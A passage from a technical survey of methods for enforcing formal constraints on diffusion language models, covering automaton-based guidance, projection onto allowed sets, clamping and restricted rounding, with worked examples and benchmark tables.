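4. It adds up the probabilities of the accepting states. With a column vector $f$ that has a one for each accepting state and zeros elsewhere, the *acceptance probability* is

$$Z(x_t) = r\,M_1 M_2 \cdots M_L\,f$$

5. It computes the gradient of $\log Z$ with respect to the vectors and uses it in the guided denoising step in place of a classifier's gradient. The guidance scale again sets the strength of the push.

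Kim and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the expression c(a|u)t, which allows only "cat" and "cut". Suppose the model gives "c" a probability of 0.7 in the first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in the second, and "t" 0.5 in the third. After the first token, the automaton has read "c" with probability 0.7. After the second, it has read "ca" with probability 0.21 and "cu" with 0.35. Both lead to the accepting state on "t", so

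$$Z = 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.28$$

The automaton ignores any probability for "a" in the first position, because no valid string starts with "a".

The gradient tells Diffinity which tokens to make more likely. Let $p_i(v)$ be the model's probability for token $v$ at position $i$, and $q_i(v)$ the same probability after excluding all invalid strings. Differentiating $\log Z$ with respect to the token's logit gives

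$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial \ell_{i,v}} = q_i(v) - p_i(v)$$

For the example, the values are:

| Position | Token | Model's probability | Probability among valid strings | Slope for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 |
| 2 | a | 0.3 | 0.375 | +0.075 |
| 2 | u | 0.5 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| 3 | t | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

All other tokens have negative slopes because they can't occur in a valid string. The transformer then converts these slopes into a direction in which to move the vectors.

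The gradient can also make tokens at different positions match. Suppose a two-token format allows only "()" and "[]", and the model gives round and square brackets a probability of 0.5 each at both positions. All the slopes are then zero. If the probability of "(" rises to 0.7, ")" has a probability of 0.7 among the valid strings but still 0.5 under the model. Its slope is therefore +0.2, and guidance moves the second position toward the matching bracket. Plaid's own token guidance can't do this because it treats each position separately.

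### Satisfaction rates

Kim and colleagues tested Diffinity on the same 180 regular expressions as the classifiers, again with 64-token texts. They generated 10 outputs with 256 denoising steps for each of the 70 JSON schemas, and 20 outputs with 1,024 steps for each of the 110 sentence patterns.

The researchers compared Diffinity with GPT-2 models that used the masking library Guidance, because Plaid is between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium in ability. They also tested LLaDA, a much stronger model, with DINGO. The table gives the percentage of valid outputs. Diffinity used a guidance scale of 2.5.

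| Constraint | GPT-2 Large with Guidance | LLaDA with DINGO | Diffinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON schema | 77.0 | 63.3 | 68.4 |
| A word at a given position from the start | 43.5 | 100.0 | 95.7 |
| A word at a given position from the end | 17.5 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Two words anywhere | 3.2 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| Two words with an exact number between them | 0.5 | 100.0 | 85.5 |
| Two words in order, any number between them | 3.5 | 95.5 | 93.8 |
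| A word with a given number of letters | 89.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |

On the sentence patterns, Diffinity met the constraint about 93 percent of the time on average, compared with 20.5 percent for GPT-2 Large. Diffinity's sentences had a perplexity close to that of Plaid's unguided text. LLaDA with DINGO met the constraint more often than Diffinity on all six kinds of pattern, but its sentences were much less fluent.

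The claim in the paper's abstract that Diffinity satisfies constraints more often than autoregressive constrained decoding is true only of the sentence patterns. All three GPT-2 models produced valid JSON more often than Diffinity, and the smallest did best, at 79.3 percent. For six of the 70 schemas, none of Diffinity's ten outputs was valid.

Some of LLaDA's JSON failures may be unfinished objects, which the proof by Suresh and colleagues doesn't rule out.

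### Why GPT-2 ran out of tokens

GPT-2's low rates on the sentence patterns come mainly from what Kim and colleagues call the "infinite repetition trap". Suppose a pattern requires one word, then "cat", then another word. After the first word, the mask allows the model to write "cat" or to add more letters to the first word. If "cat" is unlikely there, the model may keep adding letters until it reaches the limit.

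Renormalization makes this worse. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.01 percent and all tokens that lengthen the first word a total of 1.99 percent. The mask removes all other tokens, and renormalization raises these probabilities to 0.5 and 99.5 percent. If these probabilities stay the same at each step, the model will still be writing the first word after 60 tokens in about 74 percent of cases.

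The decoder by Collura and colleagues, which reserves enough tokens to finish, would force the model to continue with "cat" before the tokens run out. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of ordinary masks with a tight token limit, but not of every method that masks tokens. Diffinity avoids this problem because it works on all 64 positions together, so it can choose a first word that fits before "cat".

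### Text around the JSON and excluded schemas

The JSON comparison was also stricter for GPT-2, which had to produce the JSON object alone, while Diffinity and LLaDA could put any text before and after it. Kim and colleagues allowed this because Plaid always fills all 64 positions and doesn't stop when it generates an end-of-text token. But software that expects only JSON would reject an object surrounded by other text.

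They therefore tested two stricter requirements. When the output had to start with the JSON object, followed by an end-of-text token and then anything, Diffinity's rate fell from 68.4 to 56.8 percent. A program could cut such an output at the end-of-text token and parse what comes before it, so the lower rate is more comparable with GPT-2's 77.0 percent. When every token after the JSON object had to be an end-of-text token, only 33.6 percent of outputs met the constraint. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how rarely Plaid generates end-of-text tokens, since only 5.1 percent of its unguided samples contain one. A model that regularly ends its texts early might do better.

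The 70 schemas were also selected from an initial sample of 100. Kim and colleagues removed ten that they couldn't express as regular expressions, for example because objects could nest without limit, and another 20 whose automata had more than 230 states or 7.5 million transitions. If all 30 excluded schemas counted as failures, the JSON rate would fall from 68.4 to about 48 percent. More efficient software could probably handle some of the large automata, but the reported rate applies only to schemas the current version can process.

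### What the guidance scale reveals

Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 2.5 increased the share of valid JSON outputs from 30.4 to 68.4 percent. A scale of 1 gives the shift that follows from Bayes' rule, which would exclude every invalid text under ideal conditions. About 70 percent of the outputs at that scale were invalid, so the approximations have a large effect.

A stronger push can compensate for some of these errors. But like Plaid's token guidance, it weakens as the text gets closer to meeting the condition, because the difference between $q_i(v)$ and $p_i(v)$ cannot exceed $1-Z$.

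### Exact only for independent positions

Kim and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the exact probability of getting a valid string when each token is drawn independently from the model's distribution for that position. The proof doesn't establish their further claim that the algorithm "computes precisely" the probability that the final text will be valid, given the current noisy vectors, because the tokens of the final text can depend on one another.

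*Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proves that even an ideal denoiser of this kind gives, at each step, only the probability of each token at each position, not the joint probability of a combination of tokens. A continuous model can still produce consistent combinations because each step changes all the vectors in response to one another.

In the bracket example, suppose the current vectors will lead to either "()" or "[]" with equal probability. Round and square brackets are then equally likely at each position, so the calculation gives $Z = 0.5$, although the final text is certain to be valid. Other vectors might lead to "(]" or "[)" with equal probability. The distribution at each position would be the same, so $Z$ would again be 0.5, but the final text would certainly be invalid. No calculation that uses only these distributions can tell the two cases apart.

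Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026), in *Twist, Don't Tilt*, analyze the same calculation for masked diffusion models. They prove that it gives the probability of a valid ending if the network's predictions stay fixed from the current step onward. But the network updates its predictions after each step. In one example, the calculation gives a partial text a 0.5 probability of a valid ending, and the probability is 0.9 once the model has filled in the next token and run again. Calculating the true probability in advance would require the network's predictions for all possible future steps, which is intractable.

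In Dang and Ermon's joint sampler, such an error only distorts the odds between valid texts. Diffinity uses the probability only to calculate a gradient, so an error can move the vectors toward an invalid text, and the later steps are not guaranteed to correct it.

Some other guidance methods make a cruder approximation. According to *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026), a widely used method called diffusion posterior sampling replaces all possible final outputs with their estimated average. This ignores uncertainty about the final output and can push the sampler too strongly toward the most likely result. Diffinity keeps the uncertainty about each token and omits only the dependence between tokens.

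This omission should matter most early in generation, when the vectors could still lead to many different texts. As the noise decreases, each position usually settles on one token, and the calculation becomes more accurate. But by then, correcting a mistake may require moving several vectors at once into other tokens' regions.

### The final tokens are chosen without the automaton

Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee a valid output, because Diffinity doesn't use the automaton in the rounding step. Like Plaid, it outputs the most probable token at each position. The acceptance probability is the chance that the automaton would accept the text if the program instead drew each token at random from its distribution.

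The difference can be large. Suppose a sentence of 64 tokens must contain a certain word, which is a single token, and the model gives this token a probability of 5 percent at every position. A random draw would include the word at least once with probability

$$Z = 1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

But if some other token is more likely at every position, taking the most probable token at each one never produces the required word. Guidance would help little, because the slope for the word's logit is only about 0.002 at each position. In practice, the distributions should be much more concentrated by the last step, so the acceptance probability and the final output will usually agree more closely, though the algorithm does not guarantee that they agree.

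Diffinity therefore guarantees neither exclusion nor completion for valid texts. It always produces 64 tokens, but they may not meet the constraint. The measured rates show that guidance can make text much more likely to follow formal syntax, and that it improves substantially on trained classifiers. They don't support the claim that continuous models "can obey" formal syntax if that means they always do.

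### The cost of the gradient

Diffinity generally takes two to three times as long as unguided Plaid. The smallest automaton in the tests had 71,735 transitions, and generating one text with it took 73.6 seconds, compared with 33.3 seconds without guidance. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of transitions.

A simple expression can produce a larger automaton than a complicated one. A wildcard, which allows any text, needs a transition for nearly every token in the vocabulary. A pattern that matches two words anywhere in a sentence can therefore have more transitions than a detailed JSON schema that allows only a few tokens at each point. The matrices for an automaton with more than 3 million transitions can take up more memory than the model.

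Kim and colleagues expect better software to reduce the overhead by a factor of 10 to 100. The joint sampler by Dang and Ermon already runs similar calculations with little extra time, but it doesn't have to compute gradients. At each step, Diffinity must trace the effect of every vector on the acceptance probability through the whole transformer, and faster matrix operations wouldn't remove that part of the overhead.

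### Guidance on newer continuous models

A stronger model than Plaid might produce valid JSON more often with the same guidance. No published follow-up appears to have tested this. Kim and colleagues suggest extending the method to context-free grammars by limiting the text length, but the number of automaton states could then grow very quickly.

How easily Diffinity can be adapted to a model depends on how the model represents its tokens. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) explains that some models give each token its own vector and predict token probabilities during denoising. LangFlow and the model by Lee and colleagues both work this way, and an automaton could use their probabilities as it uses Plaid's. ELF primarily uses *contextual embeddings*, in which a token's vector also depends on the surrounding words. According to Dieleman, a model can't be trained to predict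 token probabilities directly from such a representation in the same way. Diffinity would therefore need an additional decoder to estimate token probabilities from ELF's unfinished vectors.

Recent work on guidance for these models has mostly pursued goals other than enforcing constraints. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the internal state of a finished model to make a weaker version of its prediction. The sampler then moves away from the weaker prediction and further in the direction of the full model's. This reduced the generative perplexity of the largest ELF model from 38 to 23 with about the same variety. Yang and colleagues steer Sigma by exaggerating the difference between its predictions with and without the preceding text. Both methods improve text quality, but neither includes a formal constraint.

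A *flow map*, a network that jumps directly from the vectors at one step to those at a later step, including the last, could better estimate whether the final text will be valid. Lee and colleagues train one for their model and list better steering during generation among its advantages. If the sampler adds no noise, the current vectors determine the final ones, so an automaton could check the predicted final text instead of many independent possibilities. This would largely avoid the problem with the brackets. But a trained flow map can predict the wrong final vectors, and an automaton only classifies a single text as valid or invalid, which gives no useful gradient. Guidance would still need to calculate an acceptance probability from the token distributions at the predicted endpoint and apply it as a finite push.

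## The case for projecting onto the set of allowed outputs

Guidance makes forbidden outputs less likely, but the noise that the sampler adds afterwards can still move the vectors into a forbidden region. With projection, the sampler instead takes an ordinary denoising step, including the noise, and then moves the result to the nearest point that meets the constraint. If it does this after every step, the whole path stays inside the allowed set, including the final point.

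### Projecting after every step

Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, developed this method for images, human motion and robot paths. For a set $C$ of allowed points, they define the projection as

$$P_C(x) = \arg\min_{y \in C} \lVert y - x \rVert_2^2$$

Their sampler works through a series of decreasing noise levels. At each level, it repeats this update, 100 times in their tests:

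$$x_t^{i+1} = P_C\left(x_t^i + \gamma_t\, s(x_t^i, t) + \sqrt{2\gamma_t}\,\epsilon\right)$$

The network estimates $s$, the direction in which the data become more probable, $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. If the generated output is a single number that must be at least 1, the projection changes 0.7 to 1 and leaves 1.3 unchanged.

If the projection is exact, the final projection is enough to exclude forbidden outputs. Earlier projections improve quality because they let the network adapt the rest of the sample to the constraint. In one test, images of a material had to have an exact porosity, measured by the number of dark pixels. Projecting only at the end made the images noticeably worse. Projecting throughout gave the exact porosity, with about the same image quality as a model trained to take porosity as an input.

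In another test, the model had to plan a path around obstacles. With projection, it found a collision-free path on the first attempt every time on both sets of maps. A specialized diffusion model without projection succeeded 77.1 percent of the time on one set and 53.3 percent on the other. The projected sampler took 383 seconds per path, while the other model took 0.56 seconds, partly because the projection ran on a CPU.

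### Why convexity matters

A set is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any $x$. If two points were equally near, their midpoint would also belong to the set and would be even nearer. A set that isn't convex can have more than one nearest point. For example, if the allowed numbers are those up to −0.5 and those from 0.5 upward, then −0.5 and 0.5 are equally near to 0.

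Christopher and colleagues' guarantee that samples meet the constraint applies only when the set of allowed outputs is convex. They also prove that, late enough in the process, starting an update from a projected point doesn't increase the expected size of the next correction. This second proof also assumes that the negative log-likelihood is convex, which rules out distributions with several separate peaks, and a distribution over texts is likely to have a great many.

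The path-planning problem isn't convex, because averaging a route that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right can produce a route straight through it. So the guarantee doesn't apply to this problem, and the perfect success rate is an experimental result.

Exact projection rules out forbidden outputs even when the allowed set isn't convex, because it always returns a nearest allowed point. But on a non-convex set, a numerical solver can get stuck at an allowed point that isn't the nearest, or at a point that isn't allowed.

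### The shape of the allowed region for text

Christopher and colleagues ran no experiments on text. The geometry below isn't worked out in the papers on projection, but it follows from the two rounding rules.

Under nearest-embedding rounding, a vector $x$ becomes token $v$ if it is at least as close to $e_v$ as to every other embedding $e_u$. Expanding the squared distances turns this into one linear inequality for each other token:

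$$2\,(e_u - e_v)\cdot x \le \lVert e_u \rVert^2 - \lVert e_v \rVert^2$$

The points that satisfy one inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary and form a convex set, and so do the points that satisfy all the inequalities. Every token's cell is therefore convex, and so is the set of vectors that put a certain token at a certain position. The same holds for softmax rounding if the logits are linear functions of the vector. If a deeper network computes the logits, the region can have almost any shape.

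Banning a token, by contrast, usually leaves a region that isn't convex. With embeddings at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the middle token's cell runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Banning that token leaves two separate pieces, and a tiny change in the noise decides whether a vector near 0 ends up in the left or the right one. Banning the token at 1 would leave a convex region, but this exception is of little use in practice. In a space with more dimensions, a ban leaves a convex region only if all the embeddings lie on one line and the banned token is at its end. Otherwise the region has a hole or a notch.

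Even so, a ban at a single position is easy to enforce. For a vector inside the banned token's cell, the distance to the boundary with token $u$ is

$$\frac{\lVert x - e_u \rVert^2 - \lVert x - e_v \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert e_u - e_v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the banned token. A program can calculate this for every $u$ and move the vector across the nearest boundary. It has to go slightly past the boundary, because the banned token and its neighbor tie exactly on it. Nearest-embedding rounding restricted to the allowed tokens would avoid the tie.

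Projection is harder when a rule links several positions. Let "1" have the embedding 0 and a decimal point the embedding 1, and let the rule forbid "..". The vectors (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) round to ".1" and "1.", both valid, but their average, (0.7, 0.7), rounds to "..". In general, the allowed region contains one convex block for each allowed text, and an exact projection has to find the nearest block. Dynamic programming like DINGO's could do this for a finite automaton, because squared distances add up across positions, but not for a toxicity classifier.

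A projection can also act on token probabilities. The probability distributions over a vocabulary form the *probability simplex*. Those that give a banned token a probability of zero make up one face of the simplex, which is convex because averaging two zeros gives zero. But the set of distributions in which the banned token is not the *most probable* one isn't convex. If the first of three tokens is banned, (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) are both in this set, but their average, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), isn't.

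### Projecting token probabilities

Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, use this non-convex condition. Their method works on discrete diffusion models, mainly MDLM, and projects the predicted token distributions instead of embeddings. After each denoising step, it replaces the predicted distributions $x'$ with

$$P_C(x') = \arg\min_y D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x' \,\Vert\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max(y) \in C$$

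Here $\arg\max(y)$ is the text made of the most probable token at each position. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $y$ is from the model's prediction:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x' \,\Vert\, y) = \sum_v x'_v \log\frac{x'_v}{y_v}$$

For several positions, the method adds up the divergences.

If the prediction is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the first token is banned, the nearest allowed distribution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), plus a tiny shift to break the tie. A sampler that draws tokens from this distribution at random would still choose the banned one almost 40 percent of the time. The ban holds only if the sampler always takes the most probable token, as Cardei and colleagues assume.

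Minimizing this divergence also can't give the banned token a probability of zero, because the divergence is infinite when $y_v$ is zero and $x'_v$ isn't. Swapping the two arguments removes the problem. The distribution that minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\Vert\, x')$ among all those that exclude the banned token is (0, 0.6, 0.4), the same one a logit mask produces. An ordinary mask is therefore a projection onto a convex face of the simplex.

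For a property such as toxicity, no formula gives the nearest allowed distribution, so the method searches for it:

1. A function $g$ scores the text, and the constraint sets a limit $\tau$. The violation is $\Delta g = \max(0, g - \tau)$.
2. Choosing the most probable token gives no useful gradient, so the method uses a *Gumbel-softmax* instead. This adds random noise to each token's log-probability, divides the result by a temperature and applies a softmax. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, but the result still changes smoothly with the probabilities.
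3. Gradient steps change $y$ to reduce the *augmented Lagrangian*, which combines the divergence with two penalties:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x' \,\Vert\, y) + \lambda\,\Delta g + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\Delta g^2$$

4. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the program measures the violation of the decoded text. It adds $\mu\,\Delta g$ to $\lambda$ and multiplies $\mu$ by a constant factor, up to a maximum.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the violation is small enough or it reaches the iteration limit.

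With a toxicity score of 0.55 and a limit of 0.25, the violation is 0.3. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\mu$ at 1, the penalty is 0.045. If the first round of gradient steps leaves the violation unchanged and $\mu$ doubles, $\lambda$ becomes 0.3 and the penalty rises to 0.18. The pressure keeps growing while the text violates the constraint. Guidance, the softer alternative, applies a push of limited strength at each step, even if that is too weak to satisfy the constraint.

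### Zero violations in the tests

Cardei and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 prompts with toxic content. The constraint function was a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model they fine-tuned to recognize toxic comments. The table shows the results for the strictest limit, a score of 0.25. A separate language model rated coherence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Texts above the limit (%) | Mean perplexity | Coherence |
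|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 16.1 | 46.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE | 31.5 | 26.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 34.9 | 15.7 | 57.1 |
| MDLM | 32.1 | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| MDLM with projection | 0.0 | 61.6 | 20.2 |

Projection raised MDLM's mean perplexity by about a third, from 46.7 to 61.6. The median rose only from 39.8 to 45.4, so a minority of texts probably account for much of the increase in the mean. Projection also raised the median time per text from 4.5 to 9.7 seconds, and a few very slow cases raised the mean from 4.6 to 401 seconds.

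The method also had no violations in the other four tasks. "Base model" in the table is the same kind of diffusion model without projection, and all figures are percentages of outputs that violate the constraint.

| Constraint | Base model | Best competing method | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule is easy to synthesize (strictest limit) | 89.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Molecule is not in the database | 61.5 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
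| Correct count of a letter in a word | 54.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Given word at a given position | 97.5 | 93.6 | 0.0 |

### Observed zeros and guaranteed zeros

These zeros don't all have the same explanation. For the letter counts, an ordinary program counts the letters and gives the correct number the highest probability. For the word positions, the method finds the tokens at the specified position, such as the third-to-last word, and makes the required word the most probable choice there. Both procedures should work every time if the code is correct. But neither uses a search with penalties, and the competing models had to find the answers without this help.

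The novelty test also uses an exact procedure. It goes through alternative molecules in order, starting with the one that changes the model's probabilities least, and stops at the first one that isn't in the database. Because the database is finite, the search must find one if enough different strings are possible. This is a true projection onto a non-convex set, with its own measure of distance.

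The iterative search produced the results of zero violations for toxicity and ease of synthesis, but it can reach its limit without finding an allowed text. In the toxicity test, the limit was 1,000 rounds of 10 gradient steps each. Cardei and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings on 200 prompts and again found no violations, so the result doesn't depend on one particular combination. Tests of this size can't rule out rare failures, though.

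The paper also describes no measure of toxicity apart from the classifier itself, so the search may have found texts that the classifier wrongly labels harmless. The result for molecules is stronger in this respect because the search used a trained approximation of the synthesis score, and a separate program measured the final molecules. However, the comparison counts only valid molecules, and at the strictest limit the method generated 353 of them, compared with 895 for the base model.

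### What the convergence theorem covers

Cardei and colleagues also prove a theorem about the distance between the sample and the allowed set. If $x'_t$ is the sample before the projection at one step and $x'_s$ the sample before the next projection, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x'_s, C) \le (1 - \alpha_t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x'_t, C) + \alpha_{t+1}^2 G^2$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is proportional to the step size, and $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the network's gradient. Each step shrinks the distance by a fixed proportion but can add a small amount back. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $G = 1$ throughout, the bound settles at 0.1 rather than zero.

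The theorem requires small step sizes and an allowed set that is *prox-regular*. This condition is weaker than convexity and means, roughly, that every point close enough to the set has a single nearest point in it. If the constraint is that a banned token must not be the most probable, the allowed set is not prox-regular. For example, with the first of three tokens banned, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is equally near to (0.335, 0.335, 0.33) and (0.335, 0.33, 0.335). As the first probability approaches the other two, the point gets arbitrarily close to the allowed set, but the tie remains.

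The proof also assumes that every projection is exact, so it doesn't show that the penalty search will succeed. It uses the gradient of the squared Euclidean distance, although the theorem is about the KL divergence. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect samples to stay near the allowed set, but it doesn't guarantee the zeros in the experiments.

The method by Cardei and colleagues did much worse in a later test by other researchers. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Tomasi, Moor and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a small diffusion model writing children's stories, which had to contain at least 10 ocean-related tokens. The method met this target in 38.0 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent without a constraint. Tomasi and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their version of the search took only about seven times as long as ordinary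 sampling, compared with an average of 87 times in the strictest toxicity test. Less searching may therefore explain some of the failures. Even so, the guarantee is of limited use to someone who needs an answer in a fixed time, because it depends on an unspecified amount of searching.

### A cheaper projection that works on average

Tomasi and colleagues, who work at Spotify, avoid the search by restricting the type of constraint. Each token $j$ contributes a fixed amount $b_j$, such as 1 for an ocean word and 0 for any other, and the expected total must reach a target $R$. (The contribution can also depend on the position.) For this type of constraint, a formula gives the nearest distribution:

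$$a_j = \frac{p_j\,e^{\lambda b_j}}{\sum_i p_i\,e^{\lambda b_i}}$$

If ocean words have a total probability of 1 percent, $\lambda = 3$ raises it to about 17 percent. The sampler adjusts $\lambda$ as it fills the text. A target of 10 ocean words in 256 positions is about 0.04 per position. With a step size of 1, filling 25 positions without an ocean word multiplies $\lambda$ by about 2.7, and each ocean word then divides it by about 2.6.

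The method produced enough ocean words in 92.1 percent of stories, compared with 81.9 percent for adding a fixed bonus to the ocean words' logits. The method took only 3 percent longer than ordinary sampling.

This projection uses the same direction of the KL divergence as a mask does. If $b$ is 1 for every allowed token and 0 for every banned one, the formula approaches a logit mask as $\lambda$ grows without limit, but banned tokens remain possible at any finite $\lambda$. The constraint also applies only to the average, which a generator could meet by putting 20 ocean words in half its stories and none in the rest. When every output must comply, Tomasi and colleagues suggest adding rejection sampling or a check afterwards.

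### How projection distorts the samples

Even an exact projection usually doesn't sample from the model's own distribution with the forbidden outputs removed. For example, if a number drawn from a standard normal distribution must be at least 1, about 84 percent of draws are too low, and a single projection moves all of them to exactly 1. The correct distribution would spread them over the whole range above 1. Similarly, moving text vectors out of a banned token's cell would give that token's probability to its neighbors in the embedding space, while a mask would share it among all allowed tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

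Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, point out that repeated projection can make this bias worse, until the samples collapse onto a few nearest points. They also note that many constraints make sense only for clean data. In a language model, for example, a rule about tokens means little when the vectors are still mostly noise. Their method does the following at each noise level:

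1. It takes an ordinary denoising step.
2. It adjusts the noisy sample until the network's prediction of the *clean* sample meets the constraint as closely as possible.
3. It adds fresh noise to this clean prediction to return to the current noise level.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that the repetitions would lead to the correct constrained distribution if step 2 drew a clean sample from all the allowed ones with the right probabilities. This is intractable, so they use a single prediction instead, which leaves an error that further repetitions can't remove.

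They tested the method on two-dimensional points, a chaotic physical system and global weather. For the first two, they counted a sample as valid if its error was below a small tolerance. The method produced valid samples 79.0 percent of the time on the points and 82.7 percent on the physical system, compared with 31.6 and 1.0 percent for the next best method. With the same computing budget, Projected Diffusion Models reached 1.4 and 0.8 percent. The constraints in these tests were nonlinear, so its guarantee for convex sets doesn't apply.

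The new method needs a constraint function with a gradient, and Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe leave discrete constraints to future work. A count of invalid tokens has no useful gradient because it changes only when a vector crosses into another cell. The distance to the nearest allowed cell could be used instead, but Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe didn't test anything like it. Cardei and colleagues projected token probabilities, so their results don't show how well projection works on a continuous language model's vectors either.

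### Clamping positions to allowed values

When the constraint fixes a token completely, the sampler does not need to search for the nearest allowed point. It can reset that position to the required token after every step, which researchers call *hard clamping*. This guarantees that the required token appears, but the text around it might not follow the model's distribution given that token.

*Score Mismatch and Set-Constrained Sampling in Zero-Shot Conditional Discrete Diffusion* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of clamping depends on the type of noise. In masked diffusion, where noise replaces tokens with blanks, clamping doesn't distort the predictions for the other positions. If the noise replaces tokens with random ones, clamping can introduce an error, and the paper's bound on that error depends on the vocabulary size and the number of free positions.

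They also extend clamping to positions with several allowed tokens. Their sampler, *Randomized Hard Clamping*, first draws one combination of allowed tokens for all the constrained positions, then clamps them and fills in the rest. For masked diffusion, they show how to calculate the probability of each combination exactly from the outputs of an ideal network. For example, if the first position allows "New" or "Los" and the second allows "York" or "Angeles", an ideal network trained only on the two real city names would give "New Angeles" a probability of zero.

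A real network only estimates probabilities, so it may get the relative odds of different combinations wrong. Bad estimates can't let in an excluded token, because the sampler can clamp each position only to a token on that position's list. But like separate masks, the lists apply to each position independently, so they can't exclude "New Angeles" without also excluding a real city.

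## The case for restricting the final conversion from vectors to tokens

Guidance and projection act on vectors before they become text. The model must eventually convert its vectors into tokens, however it produced them, and a program can apply the constraint during that conversion. The vectors can then be anywhere in the space, because the program determines which token each region produces.

### Why restricted rounding excludes a token

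Let $s_i(v)$ be the score of token $v$ at position $i$ in the rounding step. The score can be a logit or the negative squared distance to the token's embedding. Ordinary rounding picks the token with the highest score in the whole vocabulary. Restricted rounding searches only a set $A_i$ of allowed tokens:

$$w_i = \arg\max_{v \in A_i} s_i(v)$$

The search compares only members of $A_i$, so it can never return a token outside that set, whatever the scores are. If the model samples its final tokens instead, a logit mask gives the same guarantee as in an autoregressive model.

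This proof holds for any vector, so the search still returns an allowed token wherever noise, a failed guidance step or a hostile prompt pushes the vector. Banning a token removes its cell, and the neighboring cells expand to fill the gap. If the embeddings are at −1, 0 and 1 and the middle token is banned, the two outer cells meet at 0. Projection would have to move a vector at 0.1 out of the banned cell, but restricted rounding maps it directly to the token at 1.

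If a token is banned, the method guarantees that the text will be completed without it. A continuous model fills every position after a fixed number of steps, and the search always finds a token if $A_i$ isn't empty. The guarantee covers only the rounding step's output, so a spelling corrector that runs afterwards could reintroduce a banned word.

### Extending the ban to strings

Separate searches can't enforce a rule that links several positions. Suppose the model's final distribution gives "ca" a probability of 0.6 and "do" 0.4 in the first position, and "t" 0.7 and "g" 0.3 in the second. A publisher has banned "cat". The four possible texts are:

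| Text | Probability | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.42 | no |
| "dot" | 0.28 | yes |
| "cag" | 0.18 | yes |
| "dog" | 0.12 | yes |

Ordinary rounding takes the most probable token at each position and outputs the banned word "cat", although the allowed texts have a total probability of 0.58. Masking "t" in the second position prevents this but also rules out "dot", so the output becomes the nonsense word "cag". A mask applied from left to right also produces "cag", because it allows "ca", which is harmless by itself, and then leaves only "g" for the second position.

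Joint inference over an automaton compares whole texts instead. DINGO searches for the most probable valid text and returns "dot". The sampler by Dang and Ermon returns "dot" with probability $0.28/0.58 \approx 0.48$, "cag" with probability 0.31 and "dog" with probability 0.21. Neither method can return "cat". If the vocabulary also contains "c" and "at", an automaton defined on characters also rules out "cat" written as those two tokens.

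Nearest-embedding rounding works the same way, but with squared distances instead of probabilities. If the first vector has a squared distance of 1.0 to "ca" and 1.4 to "do", and the second has 0.6 to "t" and 1.5 to "g", the totals are 1.6 for "cat", 2.0 for "dot", 2.5 for "cag" and 2.9 for "dog". The nearest allowed text is again "dot".

A continuous model needs joint inference only once per text, so the extra time should be small even for a fairly large automaton. A masked diffusion model has to repeat joint inference at every denoising step, because each step fixes some tokens.

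Apart from ties, searching for the most probable valid text also changes only outputs that would have violated the constraint. Ordinary rounding picks the most probable text overall, so if that text meets the constraint, it is also the most probable valid text, and the search returns it.

### What joint rounding requires

The model has to supply a separate score for every token at every position. All the inference methods above multiply or add these scores along a path through the automaton.

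An automaton must also be able to check the constraint. Such an automaton always exists when the number of positions is fixed, but it can be far too large to build for deeply nested formats.

Finally, at least one allowed text of the required length must have a probability above zero. A format whose longest valid text has 40 tokens can't fill 64 positions unless it permits padding. Removing improbable tokens before the search can also eliminate every allowed text. In the "cat" example, keeping only the most probable token at each position would do this.

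A computer can also round a very small softmax probability down to zero. In single precision, this happens below about $e^{-103}$. Vectors that have settled on their tokens can easily produce logit gaps of about 103 or more, so the program should add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities.

### How existing models make the conversion

The main continuous models all produce scores for each position at the end. They differ in how they compute those scores and in whether a program could also apply the constraint earlier.

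| Model | Final conversion | Use of tokens before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM | Softmax for each vector, then the most probable token | Optional clamping to the nearest embeddings |
| Plaid and RePlaid | Softmax from the full network, then the most probable token | Token probabilities at every step |
| LangFlow | One extra run of the network, then the most probable token | Token probabilities at every step |
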